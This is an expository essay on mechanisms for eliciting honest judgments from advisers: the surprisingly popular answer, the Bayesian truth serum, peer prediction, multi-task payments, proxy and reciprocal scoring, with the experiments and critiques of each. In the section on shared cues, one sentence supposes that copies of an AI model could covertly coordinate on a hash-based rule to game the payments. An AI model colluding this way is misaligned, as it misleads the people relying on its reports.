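The two questions used to calculate what each adviser earns can also help the government decide which answer to believe. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

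One example is the statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know Philadelphia is a large and historic city. A minority says no, probably because they know the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, and those who say no expect to be outnumbered, so both groups predict a high "yes" vote. The actual "yes" vote is lower than predicted, which makes "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular.

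Prelec and colleagues show that giving more weight to confident people's answers can fail to produce the same result, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They compare an idealised version of the Philadelphia question with one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
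| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes vote predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes vote predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average predicted yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for the two questions, so no method that uses only those could get both right. The predictions differ because respondents know how people would vote in each possible world. In the Philadelphia model, 95% would vote yes if the city were the capital and 67% if it were not. A voter who isn't sure whether it is the capital predicts a figure between the two, so the average prediction must be above 67%.

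The same argument proves the result for questions with two answers. The correct answer always gets a larger share of the vote than it would have got if it were wrong. Each person's prediction is a weighted average of those two shares, so on average people underestimate the vote for the correct answer. With three or more answers, people can underestimate several at once, so the method needs a more complicated calculation that compares what the supporters of each answer predict about one another.

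The payment and the rule for choosing an answer use nearly the same comparison, but the payment gives people who know the less popular answer a reason to state it. In the Philadelphia model, the third of people who say no each earn an information score of about +0.62, and the rest lose about 0.19. The rule pays nobody and relies on people already being honest. An adviser who wants "no" to win can manipulate it by predicting very few "no" votes, which makes the actual number look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people with the truth serum, whose prediction score penalises such a prediction.

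An informed minority benefits only if it is larger than people expect. The lawyer who alone knows that the programme's legal authority may lapse has only one vote, which can't make "no" surprisingly popular, so the truth serum rewards her discovery no better than peer prediction did.

### How well the surprisingly popular answer has done

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no judgments. Three groups at MIT and Princeton, 116 people in all, judged 50 statements that a state's most populous city is its capital. Thirty-nine online workers answered 80 trivia questions, and 25 dermatologists judged whether skin lesions in 80 photographs were malignant. Twenty graduate students and a group of art professionals, mostly gallery managers, judged whether each of 90 artworks was worth more than $30,000.

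Across all the questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions for which the researchers also measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than voting weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than picking the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that difference was not statistically significant.

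In the art-price example, the rule corrects a mistake caused by a shared assumption. Most people assume that an unfamiliar artwork is cheap, because most artworks are. Each vote reflects that assumption, so a majority vote counts it many times. The average professional recognised a $100,000 work as expensive 30% of the time, and the majority did so only 10% of the time. "Expensive" became the surprisingly popular answer once it had about a quarter of the votes. A panel judging an ambitious government programme might likewise assume that most such programmes miss their goals, and a few advisers might have good evidence that this one is different.

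The size of the benefit depends heavily on the questions. On state capitals, where the most populous city is a natural wrong guess, the rule nearly halved the errors. On trivia questions it removed only 14% of them, even though the researchers had chosen the questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half. People predicted a fairly even split on 81% of the trivia questions, which left little room for surprise.

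All of these questions had answers that somebody already knew or could have looked up. Football results are a better test of forecasting. Lee and co-authors used the rule to predict American professional games in 2018. Lehmann lists this study among tests of the truth serum, but it tested the rule for choosing an answer. They first reported that the predictions of fans who called themselves extremely knowledgeable were slightly better than those of media experts, but they later published a correction saying the predictions were slightly worse. Rutchick and co-authors repeated the study in 2020 with similar results. Before a game, there may be no minority who know the answer the way some people know about Harrisburg.

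Prelec and colleagues accept that the rule can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have. They therefore suggest asking whether something is more likely than not "given current evidence". For the vaccination programme, the government would then learn the best reading of the evidence available in 2026, which may still prove wrong in 2036.

### Experiments with invented names and donations

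To test whether the payment makes people more honest, researchers need questions where they can detect dishonesty. Weaver and Prelec asked people which names, brands and technical terms they recognised, without telling them that a third of the items were made up. Some participants also received a bonus for every item they claimed to recognise (10 cents in the first experiment, 25 cents in the second), which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

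In the first experiment, with 133 participants, the third with the highest truth serum scores received $25 each. In the control group, a random third received $25 each. In the second experiment, with 117 students, people in the truth serum groups earned $1.50 per point of information score, and after each item they saw how much each answer paid. The control group earned 25 cents an item.

| Payment | Invented items recognised, first experiment | Invented items recognised, second experiment | Real items recognised, first experiment | Real items recognised, second experiment |
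|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 24% | 58% | 58% |
| Bonus for recognising | 42% | 55% | 71% | 77% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% | 57% | 54% |
| Truth serum and bonus | 14% | 16% | 57% | 56% |

The truth serum groups claimed to recognise far fewer invented items than the control group, and about as many real ones. In the first experiment they also spent nearly a minute longer on the survey, which suggests that part of the effect came from answering more carefully. Even so, 54% of the truth serum group in the second experiment claimed to recognise the invented grammatical term "interjunction", presumably because they honestly thought they had seen it.

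The scores mostly matched the theory's predictions. In the first experiment's truth serum group, people scored an average of −0.99 when they claimed to recognise an invented item and +0.34 when they admitted they didn't know it. In the second experiment, people's total scores over 60 items correlated at 0.69 with their ability to tell real items from invented ones. A government with dozens of comparable questions to ask could use such totals to decide whose answers deserve weight.

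But the scores favoured honesty only when most people were honest. Weaver and Prelec also calculated them for the group that was paid a bonus for exaggerating and received no truth serum payment. In that group, claiming to recognise an invented item would have earned +0.23, and admitting ignorance +0.08. False claims scored higher because many people exaggerated and few expected others to, which made those claims more common than predicted. If many advisers on a panel have an undisclosed interest in the programme, the formula could reward them for answering according to that interest.

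In another experiment, 70 people received a small bonus for each item they said they recognised. Those who also signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items. The others, who were paid using the truth serum, claimed to recognise 21%.

Weaver and Prelec also used the method on a question closer to a policy judgment. They asked 114 people to vote on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, an American public arts agency. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical, a common pattern in surveys about public goods. When the researchers paid people for hypothetical votes based on their truth serum scores, support fell to 47%, or 50% among people who had practised on the recognition task. These figures are imprecise because the groups averaged fewer than 30 people, but the gap between 76%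 and 44% is large.

Barrage and Lee (2010), in *A penny for your thoughts*, had found a weaker effect with similar votes. According to Lehmann, 40% of their students supported a donation when it was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. The truth serum reduced the hypothetical figure only to 66%, no better than warning people about the bias. It worked only on women and on people new to such experiments, which would be a serious limitation for a panel of experienced advisers.

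### Does the assurance do the work?

In all but one of these experiments, the researchers told participants that honest answers would score higher but didn't explain the formula. Weaver and Prelec's instructions said that an MIT professor had recently invented "Truth Scoring" and published it in *Science*, and that people who tell the truth score higher overall. Barrage and Lee call their version "faith-based". Lehmann calls the practice the "intimidation method" and argues that most of this research tests the effect of the assurance rather than the mechanism. If participants just believe what the researchers tell them, a random number would work as well as the formula. Psychologists have long obtained franker answers by connecting people to a fake lie detector, and an announcement about an algorithm from MIT may work in a similar way.

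Frank and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in much larger online experiments. They asked people to flip a coin five times in private and paid a cent for each head reported. In the control group of 2,032 people, 43% of reported flips were tails. Another 1,822 people read that an algorithm would measure their honesty and that the top third would earn a 50-cent bonus. They never saw a score while reporting, and 47% of their reported flips were tails. Honest reporting would give 50%, so the message removed more than half of the apparent cheating.

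In a similar experiment with dice, some participants saw the current score beside each possible answer and others only read the message. Both groups' reports looked more honest than the control group's. The group that saw the scores reported rolls slightly closer to what fair dice would produce, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Frank and colleagues concede that the message might work no better than "the threat of an angry god". They did rule out higher pay as an explanation, since paying the control group more did not make it more honest.

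There is also a theoretical reason to credit the message in these experiments. Like peer prediction, the truth serum needs each person's evidence to be informative about other people's. One person's flip of a fair coin is not evidence of how anyone else's landed, so the formula gave these participants no particular reason to report their flips truthfully.

When people have little reason to lie, the method may have nothing to correct. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022), in *Incentives in surveys*, asked people about their health and well-being and paid some of them by the truth serum. The payment made no difference under normal conditions. The researchers then created a bias by preselecting one of the answers, which makes people more likely to keep it. The payment reduced this bias on the well-being questions, which *Incentives in surveys* attributes to greater effort, but it still had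 no effect on the health questions.

Weaver and Prelec's third experiment is the best reply to the objection, because it removed the assurance that honesty would pay. They told 27 people only that their earnings would depend on their own responses and those of earlier participants. After each item, the participants saw what each answer paid. They claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on. On the last 15 items, they claimed fewer than either the control group or the truth serum group from the previous experiment, although only the difference from the control group was statistically significant. Participants could therefore learn honesty from the payments without that assurance.

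This is only a partial reply, because the study was small and its comparison groups came from a different experiment. The researchers did not ask for predictions, and they took the payments from a fixed list from the earlier truth serum group, whose members had been told that honesty pays. Participants in the third experiment could learn from these payments, but their answers did not affect one another's payments. The result therefore doesn't show that a group would become honest if its own answers set the payments from the start. An adviser asked once about a single programme would also have no chance to learn over 60 items, unless the government first ran practice rounds on other questions.

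More recent tests have been less encouraging. Neville and Williams (2025) tested the method in *Does Truth Pay?*, a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the design before data collection. The researchers expected truth serum payments to make people admit to more socially undesirable views, but the truth serum groups agreed with such statements less than the comparison group did. Adding a payment partway through, to make the incentive more convincing, did not significantly help. *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, an earlier registered report by Schoenegger and Verheyen, also challenged the method's effectiveness.

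A government could decide that it doesn't matter why people are honest and just tell them that honesty pays best. Lehmann objects that this may be false, because honesty pays best only if other people are honest and the theory's assumptions hold. In at least one study he reviews, honest respondents did not earn the most. Survey participants may never find this out, but advisers whom a government pays year after year can compare their answers with their earnings and may stop believing what they were told.

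## Collusion, shared cues and scoring across many tasks

Advisers who compare their answers with their earnings may also notice that they would all earn more if none of them reported what their studies found. They might meet and agree on what to say, which is explicit collusion, or drift towards whichever answers have been paying best without discussing it. They might also base their reports on a shared cue, which is something they can all see that makes their reports agree but isn't evidence about the truth. Shared cues are the hardest to detect, because the reports still vary from one programme to the next, as honest reports would.

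### What false reports earn

Under peer prediction, two advisers who always say "favourable" earn 0.898 points each, compared with 0.782 for honest reporting, and save the cost of their studies. If the government pays $278 for a match and charges $278 for a mismatch, an honest adviser earns just enough on average to cover her $100 study, while the two who always say "favourable" each keep the full $278.

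With the 90% prior, always saying "favourable" scores 0.953, always saying "unfavourable" scores 0.621, and honest reporting scores 0.813 on average. The highest-scoring dishonest strategy is therefore to give the answer everyone already expected, so participants can easily settle on it without communicating.

Two advisers can also invert their signals, each reporting the opposite of what she found. In the two-signal example they still match 68% of the time and still earn 0.782, so neither gains by changing. Inverting earns no more than honesty, so a panel has little reason to start doing it. But if both advisers inverted their signals and reported "favourable", the government would put the chance of success at 94% when it was actually 6%.

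### Payments designed to resist collusion

Miller and colleagues expected people to settle on honesty anyway, because respondents often can't communicate and many prefer to tell the truth. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2009) looked for payments that would rely less on this. Gao, Mao and colleagues explain in *Trick or Treat* (2014) that if the operator compares each report with only one peer's, some constant answer will always pay more than honesty. With four or more respondents, the operator can instead compare each report with all the others and give the highest reward for agreeing with most of them but not all.

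Suppose the government has four advisers and gives an adviser one point if exactly two of the other three made the same report as she did. If the others are honest, an adviser with a favourable study expects 0.33 points if she reports it truthfully and 0.15 if she lies. If all four always say "favourable", each agrees with three others instead of two, so nobody gets a point.

The advisers can still exploit this payment rule if three of them always say "favourable" and the fourth always says "unfavourable". The three then earn a full point each, about three times what they would earn by reporting honestly. The fourth earns nothing, but she can't earn more by changing only her own report, and the others can share their winnings with her. Gao and colleagues note that no payment rule of this kind for four people can eliminate both the constant answers and the three-to-one splits. The design is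 therefore more useful against drift than against a conspiracy, because four strangers who can't talk will find it hard to decide which of them should give the different answer.

### The trick-or-treat experiment

Gao and colleagues then tested whether real people find the better-paid patterns. They told American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a story about children collecting sweets on Halloween. A house is equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears, or type B, where 70% are M&M's. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown asks all the children which sweet they got and pays each child according to the claims.

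The sweet represents the signal, and the clown represents the operator. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds with the same partners. They couldn't communicate, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims. Each worker received $1 plus a bonus equal to her average payment per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. In a comparison condition, 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round.

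| Payment | Expected pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Games that ended in a coordinated false pattern | Games that ended honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, matching on "M&M's" pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% (all "M&M's") | About 5% or fewer |
| Three players, both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% (all "gummy bears") | Under 4% |
| Four players, giving the same answer is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% (three-to-one splits) | None |
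| Four players, giving the same answer pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% (all "M&M's") | None |

Under the first payment, only 8% of groups began with every player claiming M&M's. A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to doing so during the game. Under the second payment, gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of sweets, and players used that difference to coordinate. Some said in the exit survey that they did this deliberately. The researchers had hoped that two equally good false answers would leave players unable to choose between them.

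The third and fourth payments, both for four players, used Jurca and Faltings's approach. They stopped players from coordinating but did not make them honest. Under the third payment, only 20% of players were honest throughout, and more than half used a strategy close to random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what to do. Under the fourth, 16% were honest throughout. Among the people on flat pay, two-thirds were honest in every round, although they had no financial reason to be.

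Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes about as much effort as strategic play. Honesty took no effort in their game, since players only had to report the sweet on the screen. Lehmann argues that this heavily favours flat pay, which may do less well when a forecast takes real work. The game also made strategic play unusually easy, because players had the payment table in front of them and many rounds to learn, and the instructions stressed that they could claim either sweet. Gao and colleagues suggest reshuffling the groups after every round in future experiments. Unlike the others, players on flat pay played alone and never saw anyone else lying.

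The experiment therefore can't show whether a government would get better forecasts from a flat fee. It is much stronger evidence against expecting people to choose honesty just because it is one of several equilibria. Drifting away from honesty takes repeated rounds, so it is possible in a standing panel that receives a payment statement every year but not in a panel that judges one vaccination programme.

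### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

If the advisers judge several programmes, the government can tell constant answers from informative ones by comparing answers across programmes. An adviser who always says "favourable" will agree with a peer who does the same when they judge the same programme, but they will agree just as often when they judge different programmes. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh used this observation to design a payment rule for yes-or-no reports.

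Suppose Ann and Ben both judge programme A, Ann also judges programme B, and Ben also judges programme C. Ann earns a point if their reports on A match, and loses a point if her report on B matches his report on C. In the two-signal example, honest reports match 68% of the time on the same programme and 50% of the time on different ones, so Ann earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average if both are honest. She averages zero if both always say "favourable" (1 − 1) or both toss coins (0.5 − 0.5).

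The payment also removes the incentive to suppress surprising reports that output agreement created. With the 90% prior, an adviser who has seen an unfavourable study and reports it will match an honest peer's report on the same programme 38.5% of the time and on a different programme 26% of the time. If she reports "favourable" instead, she will match 61.5% and 74% of the time, respectively. If each of her reports counts once towards the reward and once towards the deduction, she gains 0.125 on average by revealing the unfavourable study and loses 0.125 by hiding it. The government doesn't need to know the prior, because the deduction adjusts for how common each answer is.

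In 2016 Shnayder and co-authors extended the idea to questions with more than two answers, in a method called correlated agreement. Suppose advisers can call the evidence for a programme strong, mixed or weak, and that when one honest adviser says "strong", another often says "mixed". The operator treats two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would produce, so "strong" and "mixed" may count as a match. It then rewards agreement on the same task and penalises agreement between different tasks. The operator must know or estimate which answers tend to occur together.

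Kong and Schoenebeck generalised the approach in 2019 by paying for mutual information, a measure of how much one person's reports reveal about another's. It is zero if the reports are unrelated, and by the data processing inequality it never rises when someone garbles her reports, for example by replacing some of them with coin tosses or merging two answers into one. An adviser paid in this way can't gain by garbling even if her peer is dishonest, which is a stronger guarantee than a truthful equilibrium. Swapping the labels destroys no information, though, so advisers who invert their signals earn as much as honest ones.

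### How many tasks the operator needs

The usual measure of mutual information depends on the exact long-run frequency of each pair of reports. No payment based on a fixed number of tasks can equal it on average in every case, so Kong and others looked for measures that work with a fixed number of tasks.

Aznag and colleagues, whose August 2026 results set the minimum at four shared tasks, also show that the payment for yes-or-no reports on four or five tasks is unique apart from its scale. The probabilities of the four possible pairs of reports form a two-by-two table. The expected payment is 16 times the square of the table's determinant, which is the product of the two probabilities on one diagonal minus the product of the two on the other. In the two-signal example, two honest advisers both say "favourable" 34% of the time, both say "unfavourable" 34% of the time, and disagree in each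 of the two possible ways 16% of the time. The determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09, so the expected payment is 16 × 0.09² = 0.13.

For four tasks, the operator can use these rules:

- If the advisers agree on all four programmes, calling two favourable and two unfavourable, each earns 8/3 of a point. They earn the same if they disagree on all four and each says "favourable" twice.
- If each of the four possible pairs of reports occurs once, each adviser loses 4/3 of a point.
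- Otherwise nobody gains or loses anything.

Honest advisers in the example receive nothing about 84% of the time. To make four $100 studies worthwhile, the government would have to pay about $8,230 in the good case and charge about $4,115 in the bad one. If each study were right only 55% of the time, the expected payment would fall from 0.13 points to 0.0001 points.

The payment of 0.18 needed only two reports from each adviser because it assumes honest reports agree more often than they would by chance. If Ann's and Ben's sources were biased in opposite directions, their honest reports might agree less often than that, and Ann could gain by inverting hers. The determinant payment doesn't need this assumption. Apart from its scale, it is the square of the 0.18 payment, so it is positive whichever way the signals are related, but estimating a square takes twice as many tasks.

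Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, proves that when both respondents choose among n answers, a payment of this kind needs at least 2n tasks, and that 2n are enough. An adviser who states her probability in one of ten bands would have to judge 20 programmes alongside the same peer. If the two respondents have lists of different lengths, say five bands for one and yes or no for the other, the one with the longer list can't receive any nonzero payment with this guarantee. With three or more answers, the determinant payment can be zero even if the reports are related. Kong offers a four-task payment for lists of any length, but it protects only against swapping labels, ignoring one's signal, or mixing the two.

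Aznag and colleagues also consider varying the number of tasks. One of their payments needs three tasks on average, because the operator asks for more reports only if the first two pairs are identical. In that case, the payment grows with the number of further questions, and an adviser can prolong the questioning by avoiding the answer that would end it.

All these results assume that signals are related in the same way on every task and that each adviser treats every task alike. Aznag and colleagues cite a 2026 note in which Frongillo shows that, under the determinant payment, honesty remains best even if an adviser coordinates her own answers across tasks, provided her peer treats every task alike. Finding enough similar tasks is harder. A government may receive hygiene reports on 20 restaurants every week, but few governments launch 20 comparable ten-year programmes at once. If a government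 adds railways and software projects to make up the number, advisers may agree simply because everybody knows that software projects tend to fail.

### When everyone reports the same cue

Suppose half of all proposals are longer than 100 pages, and that length has nothing to do with success. If every adviser says "favourable" about the long proposals and "unfavourable" about the short ones, two advisers will agree every time on the same programme and half the time on different ones. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, nearly three times what advisers earn by reporting their evidence honestly. Every payment worked out for the example has the same weakness.

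| Payment per adviser | All honest | All say "favourable" | All invert their signals | All report the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on the same task minus agreement on different tasks | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Four-task determinant payment | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown raised this problem in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Their main example is students who grade one another's essays. Every grader can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. Designers of multi-task payments had proved that no other equilibrium paid more than honesty, but they had assumed that each respondent has only one signal about each task.

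The researchers prove that this guarantee is impossible once people have several signals. For any scheme that bases payments only on the reports and works without knowing how the signals are distributed, there is a situation in which respondents would all be better off reporting a cue that takes no effort to observe than doing the work. If the cue produces the same pattern of agreement as the real evidence, the scheme must pay the same for both, so respondents gain by saving the effort. A cue on which people often disagreed could pay less, but the operator can't tell from the reports whether people used a cue or the evidence. For example, two advisers who both knew the truth about every programme would also agree every time and earn the same 0.5.

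Colluders can create a shared cue on purpose. The researchers point out that anyone can hash a task's description, which means running the text through a fixed formula that produces an effectively random number, and use that number to give each answer about equally often. Advisers could agree to say "favourable" whenever the number is even. Their reports would then pass any test designed to catch people who always give the same answer. Copies of one AI model might settle on such a rule without communicating.

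If the cue is unrelated to the outcome, an adviser who adopts it alone scores zero on average, because her reports match honest peers' no more often than chance. A cue weakly related to the outcome is more dangerous. Suppose the sponsoring department's reputation predicts the outcome correctly 60% of the time and, given the outcome, is independent of the studies. An adviser who reports that reputation while her peers report honestly scores 0.06 on average. Honest evidence would score 0.18, but reporting the reputation takes no effort. Once about a fifth of the panel has switched, the cue scores higher than evidence, so even an adviser who could study the evidence without effort would do better by switching. The whole panel could then gradually adopt the cue without anyone proposing it.

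Advisers can do the same damage without trying to game the payment. Suppose they all read the same pilot study, which is right 80% of the time, instead of each running their own. They report its findings honestly, agree on every programme and earn 0.5. If the government treats two "favourable" reports as independent, it will put the chance of success at 94%, when it is really 80%. The payment therefore rewards advisers for relying on the same source, although a second opinion is most useful to the government when it draws on a different source.

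### Occasional checks against a trusted evaluation

The obvious response is spot-checking. In a classroom, teaching assistants can regrade a random sample of essays. The assistants' grades may contain random error, but they must be unbiased.

Suppose the government pays $2,000 a point, and a trusted evaluator can run a study as accurate as an adviser's. When the government checks a report, it scores the adviser's agreement with the evaluator on the same programme minus their agreement on different programmes. An honest adviser expects $360 from a check, and one who reports an irrelevant cue expects nothing. If the government pays a flat fee for each report it doesn't check, a $100 study is worthwhile for an adviser when the government checks more than 28% of reports, whatever the other advisers do.

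If the government replaces the flat fee with a payment for agreement with peers, an honest panel still earns $360 per judgment, or $260 after paying for the study. A panel that reports the cue earns $1,000 for every report the government leaves unchecked, so honesty pays better only when the government checks more than 74% of reports. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown put "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse" in their subtitle because the checks have to outweigh the peer payment's reward for coordinating, which a flat fee doesn't offer.

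The researchers had already used checks and flat rewards for peer grading in a large class, and report that the system worked well over three years. De Alfaro and co-authors proposed another system, which arranges students in layers, checks only the top layer against a few trusted grades, and rewards students in each lower layer by comparing their reports with those of other students. With strong enough incentives at the top, honesty is the only equilibrium, but every student has to know which layer she is in.

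The government can check fewer proposals if it pays more per point. At $20,000 a point, the share it must check falls from 28% to 2.8%. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown count only the number of checks and treat rewards as free, which suits grades and badges better than public money. For a ten-year programme, finding a trusted evaluation to check against is the larger difficulty. The government could pay an independent team to investigate a random sample of proposals in depth, but that would reward agreement with the team. If its members are also impressed by long proposals or rely on the same pilot study, the checks would reward judgments based on those cues instead of catching them.

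### Peer payments in a forecasting tournament

Most of these arguments concern people who rate things, but Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020) tried correlated agreement on forecasts in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*. For a week in October 2018, 891 Mechanical Turk workers forecast 18 events in sport, politics, the economy and entertainment, such as whether Bitcoin would trade above $6,500 on the Saturday. They could update their forecasts at any time.

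The researchers compared four groups of workers. The first was paid after the events, based on the Brier score, and the second was paid daily, based on correlated agreement. The third received both kinds of payment, each at half the usual rate. The fourth was paid by the Brier score, but its members also learned each day which quarter of the group they fell into for agreement with peers. To apply correlated agreement to probabilities, the researchers divided the probabilities into ten bands and used data from an earlier forecasting tournament to decide which bands counted as agreeing. They averaged each worker's score over pairings with 100 others, which reduced the role of luck.

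Daily peer payments led people to return more often and revise their forecasts more. Ranks without money reduced the number of return visits across all workers, but increased the number and size of revisions among the 75 most active.

The extra activity did not clearly improve accuracy. On a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1, the four groups' average final scores ranged from 0.717 to 0.726, and the differences were not significant. On the easier questions, the groups that received daily peer payments did significantly worse under some ways of combining the forecasts. Mandal and colleagues suggest that the money encouraged people to revise forecasts that needed little revision.

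They nevertheless expect Brier payments with daily ranks to work best over longer periods, and say a week was too short to show it. Lehmann calls that conjecture dubious and says it is the only thing connecting the study's method to long-term forecasting. He also points out that the workers did worse than a random guesser. Stating 50% every time would have scored 0.75, better than the average in any group. That is a fair criticism of the individual forecasts, but the workers collectively had some information, because simply averaging their forecasts raised the scores to between 0.79 and 0.81.

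Lehmann's other main objection is that the workers were in effect playing against people from the earlier tournament, who had good reason to be honest. The paper describes using the tournament data more narrowly, to define agreement and set the scale of the payments. Even so, a seven-day study of events that all resolved on schedule can't show how peer payments would affect forecasts for 2036. It does suggest that peer payments can keep people working on a question while they wait for the outcome, which would be useful over ten years if the work improved the forecasts.

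Peer scores may be more useful for deciding whose forecasts to trust than for deciding whom to pay. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used them to estimate forecasters' skill in 14 existing sets of human forecasts, without any record of past performance. Giving more weight to the forecasters who scored well made the combined forecasts more accurate than those from a variety of existing methods. The forecasters had already answered, so they could not change their answers to raise their peer scores. Advisers who knew that a government would weight their advice by peer score could change their answers, and those who cared about the decision would have a reason to.

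## How reciprocal scoring works and what it assumes

An individual peer's judgment is a poor substitute for the truth, because her study may have been misleading. A group's combined forecast is usually more accurate than its members' individual forecasts, so it may be a better substitute. Proxy scoring means scoring a forecast against such an estimate. Reciprocal scoring is a version in which two teams of proven forecasters predict each other's forecasts. Its designers argue that each forecaster then does best by trying to work out the truth.

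### Scoring against a combined estimate

In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) wanted to score forecasts as soon as people had made them. For example, questions about which party will win each of the 50 American states all resolve on the same day, which is too late to learn whose forecasts deserve more weight.

Their main rule is the quadratic score with a proxy in place of the outcome, 1 − (p − t)², where p is the forecast and t is the proxy. They prove that honesty earns the best expected score if and only if the proxy is unbiased. For an event with a 70% chance, the proxy must average 70%, though it need not equal 70% on any particular question. The outcome itself meets this condition, since it is 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. An ordinary proper scoring rule is therefore a special case of proxy scoring.

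The simple average of other people's forecasts does not meet the condition. In the two-signal example, an adviser with a favourable study believes 80% but expects honest peers to average 60.8%, so she does best by reporting 60.8%, as she would under output agreement.

Witkowski and colleagues reduce this bias by pushing the average, m, away from 50%. Their formula is mᵏ ÷ (mᵏ + (1 − m)ᵏ). They set k to 2 because that value had worked best on earlier forecasting data. If two advisers in the example both say 80%, the formula gives 94%, which is right if they read independent studies. If they read the same study, k should be 1. The operator therefore has to know how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps.

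Some bias can remain even when the evidence is independent. With a large panel of honest advisers, the adjusted average is 82% if the programme will succeed and 18% if it will fail. An adviser with a favourable study believes success is 80% likely, so she expects the adjusted average to be 69% and still gains by reporting less than 80%. In a panel of two, counting her own report in the average would raise the figure she expects to exactly 80%. But she could then pull the adjusted average towards her own forecast, and she would do better by saying 95%.

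Witkowski and colleagues accept that any proxy built from forecasts will be slightly biased, but argue that forecasters are "perhaps unlikely" to know the bias, as they would need to in order to exploit it. That is reasonable for the exact size of the bias, but every adviser in the two-signal example can work out its direction. Scoring an adviser against a later forecaster who knows everything she knows and more would remove the bias. Self-resolving markets use this idea.

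### Two teams that predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) choose the people who supply the proxy more carefully. They propose recruiting forecasters with strong records on resolved questions, such as the "superforecasters" who excelled in tournaments funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The organiser divides the forecasters into two independent teams. Members can share evidence and argue within their own team, but each makes her own prediction of the other team's median forecast. The smaller the squared distance between her prediction and that median, the larger her prize.

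The prize rewards intersubjective accuracy, which is skill at predicting what other forecasters will say rather than what will happen. The organiser can pay it within days, even if the question is about the next century or a policy that nobody will adopt.

Reciprocal scoring is especially useful for questions about cause and effect. Suppose an organiser asks forecasters how many people will die of COVID-19 if the government requires masks, and how many if it doesn't. Forecasters may predict more deaths with the requirement, even if they think masks save lives, because governments are more likely to require masks when an epidemic is bad. Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged, and compare the answer with a baseline forecast. No outcome could settle that comparison, but two teams can still predict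 each other's answers.

Reciprocal scoring may lead forecasters to study one another instead of the world. Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) compares professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice is closest to the average choice, so each reader tries to guess what the others will pick, knowing that they are doing the same. Keynes allowed that some investors ignore this game and rely on honest long-term estimates, and he thought it made a vast difference whether such people predominated.

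Reciprocal scoring depends on finding such people. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the method, describes the hoped-for result as a Schelling point, the answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, that answer should be the most accurate one. But a well-known published estimate can also be a Schelling point, and it is easier to find than the most accurate answer.

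### The case for expecting honest forecasts

Karger and colleagues begin with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick Google search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three win a prize if their answers match, and nothing otherwise.

This game has three simple equilibria, one for each answer, because when all three forecasters agree, anyone who changes her answer loses the prize. The organiser can't rule out the two lazy equilibria by looking at the forecasts, because she doesn't know that 500 million is the careful answer.

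To eliminate them, Karger and colleagues add four premises:

- Anna always does the serious modelling.
- Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster like her is taking part, though they need not know who it is.
- The prize is large enough to justify the work.
- Everyone expects that all forecasters who do the work will reach the same answer.

Bob and Charlie can then win only by answering 500 million, so that is the only equilibrium. Karger and colleagues point out that the same argument works with a million forecasters.

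The argument is valid for this prize, but not for the one they propose to use in practice. Anna alone can stop the others from winning with a lazy answer if every answer has to match, but she can't if the prize depends on a team's median. Suppose each team has 50 members, including one Anna, and the other 49 all say 100 million. Both medians are then 100 million, so the lazy forecasters match their targets and have no reason to change. Removing the lazy equilibrium would take a majority of people like Anna, which is close to Keynes's condition that such people predominate.

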